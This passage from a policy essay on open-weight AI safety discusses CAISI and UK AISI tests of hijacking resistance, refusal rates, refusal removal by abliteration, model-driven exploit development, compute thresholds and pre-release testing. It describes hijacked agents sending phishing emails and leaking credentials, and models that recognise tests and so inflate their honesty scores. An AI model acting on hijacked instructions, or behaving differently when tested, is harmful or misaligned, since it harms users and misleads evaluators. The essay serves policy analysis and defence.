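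CAISI first tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and other models, using whichever worked best on each model for a given task and kind of document. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated attacker that adapts to the model. GLM-5.2 resisted this attacker longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. The adaptive test covered only one malicious task, and the closed models ran with their developers' extra safeguards while the open-weight models ran without any, so the gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models may not come from the models themselves.

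This resistance may not extend far beyond known attacks. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3 each resisted fewer than a tenth of the hijacking scenarios. The only government assessment of Kimi K3, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), did not cover hijacking.

GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, even with a public jailbreak, but it refused none of the tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit without stating one. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

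Commercial incentives may explain why GLM-5.2 did better on hijacking than on refusals. Hijacked agents harm a company's own customers, so the company has a reason to pay for protection against hijacking. Refusals mostly protect other people, and they can annoy customers with legitimate purposes. If this explanation is right, developers of cheap models will underspend mainly on refusals.

### Harm to users and misuse by users

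Hijacking harms the person who relies on the model. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Overconfidence and false statements also harm users, as when someone acts on an invented fact. These users have no reason to remove a model's protections and may add their own, such as a filter or a person who checks important answers. The number of people exposed can grow quickly. CAISI reports that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

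Someone who wants to misuse a model and has its weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can train the refusals away or use abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusals. CAISI therefore treats its refusal tests on open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. UK AISI adds that after releasing the weights, a developer can't monitor private copies, ban users or withdraw the model. Making a jailbreak take hours instead of minutes can deter misuse of a closed model, but it does little once anyone can download the weights.

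For open-weight models, leaving dangerous knowledge out may help more. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but that the effect might not survive fine-tuning. This kind of protection conflicts with truthfulness, because a small model that stores few rare facts is less reliable for ordinary users but may also be less useful to someone looking for an obscure technical detail. Efficiency gains do not carry over to rare facts, which could make some misuse harder, at least until the model can search for what it lacks.

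How much misuse an open-weight model adds depends on what it can do. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. The simulation had no active defenders, and in a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit. Its attempts still show that an open-weight model can attack small, poorly defended systems without much human help.

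Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a more practical threat, in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the updates. Defenders can respond by shipping fixes faster and by using stronger closed models to find flaws first. They have a few months to do so because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but this delay helps organizations much less if they rarely update their software.

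### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws single out models by their training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. Such thresholds are useful because a developer knows before training whether a model will exceed them. They also put the burden on the largest developers, who are likely to encounter new dangerous capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues argue that oversight of these developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

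The access effect makes any fixed threshold less useful each year. If the compute needed for a capability falls 3-fold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 FLOP in 2.1 years, or in about seven months if it falls 60-fold a year. No single threshold can keep covering the capability while applying only to the largest developers. It would have to fall as fast as the compute requirement to cover the capability, which would soon bring in many more developers, but rise about fivefold a year to keep pace with the largest developers' training runs.

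Barnett proposes lowering compute thresholds as methods improve and, under an international agreement to restrain AI, restricting research that makes training more efficient. Barnett also warns that a threshold could fail if developers train one model across many small, unmonitored clusters, or if a weaker model becomes dangerous when run for longer. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy suggests governments may need to regulate data, algorithms and new research as well as compute.

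Restricting efficiency research could backfire if governments want safer models as well as fewer dangerous ones. A ban on the techniques that made ordinary image classifiers faster to train would also have kept robust classifiers expensive to train. Barnett's case for restrictions is based on preventing capabilities so dangerous that no available protection would be enough, and in that situation giving up cheaper protection is a small loss.

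Training compute is also a poor measure of how well a model resists attack, because models with similar capability differ widely in their resistance. A compute threshold can therefore determine who has to run safety tests, but it can't replace the tests.

### Testing before release

A government could require developers to report results for hijacking, calibration and honesty alongside capability. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek and US models revealed differences that an accuracy score would not have shown. Buyers could use such results to decide which model to trust with their email, and reporting might also give developers a commercial reason to pay for protection.

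The main objection is that a passing score can be misleading. GLM-5.2 looked perfectly secure against public attacks but was vulnerable to an attacker who adapted. A fixed test would reward developers for training against known attacks, but if the test keeps changing, it is hard to tell whether this year's model is more secure than last year's. Models also increasingly recognize tests, which could inflate their honesty scores.

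CAISI hosted the Chinese models on its own servers and warns that the companies' own services might give different results, especially for security. Testing an open-weight model before release covers only the original version, and users may later compress it, fine-tune it or remove its refusals. Hijacking results would still help ordinary users who run the model unchanged, but a government could learn little from refusal results about what someone determined to misuse the model could do.

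Mandatory tests could also favor large companies. If a thorough evaluation costs the same for every model, it takes a larger share of a small developer's budget, just as a fixed amount of safety training does. A government could reduce this burden by running the tests itself, as CAISI and UK AISI already do for some models, but it would have to choose which of many releases to test. One country's rules also cannot stop a developer elsewhere from publishing weights online.

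### Publishing cheap safety methods

If protection is expensive mainly because each company has to develop its own, publishing the methods would lower the cost for everyone. The further training that cut successful attacks on GPT-5 mini by about two thirds is a promising candidate, because it works on a small model and doesn't seem to reduce helpfulness. Publication would help most against hijacking, because both developers and users want that protection.

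Some of the best methods are dangerous to share. An automated attacker such as GPT-Red can be used to train a model to resist attacks, but someone else could use it to attack models without that training. Because attacks often transfer from robust models to weaker ones, the cheapest models would be the most exposed. Companies could limit the danger by keeping the attacker private and sharing only the trained defenses or a filtered set of examples. However, defenders would then be preparing for a fixed set of attacks.

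A published method also helps only the models whose developers use it. Temperature scaling needs just a few hundred questions and a laptop, yet many models remain badly overconfident. Developers are most likely to adopt an easy method like this if it comes built into standard training software or if customers ask for it. Neither would do much to protect refusals in open-weight models, because someone who wants to misuse a model can remove them, however easy they were to add.
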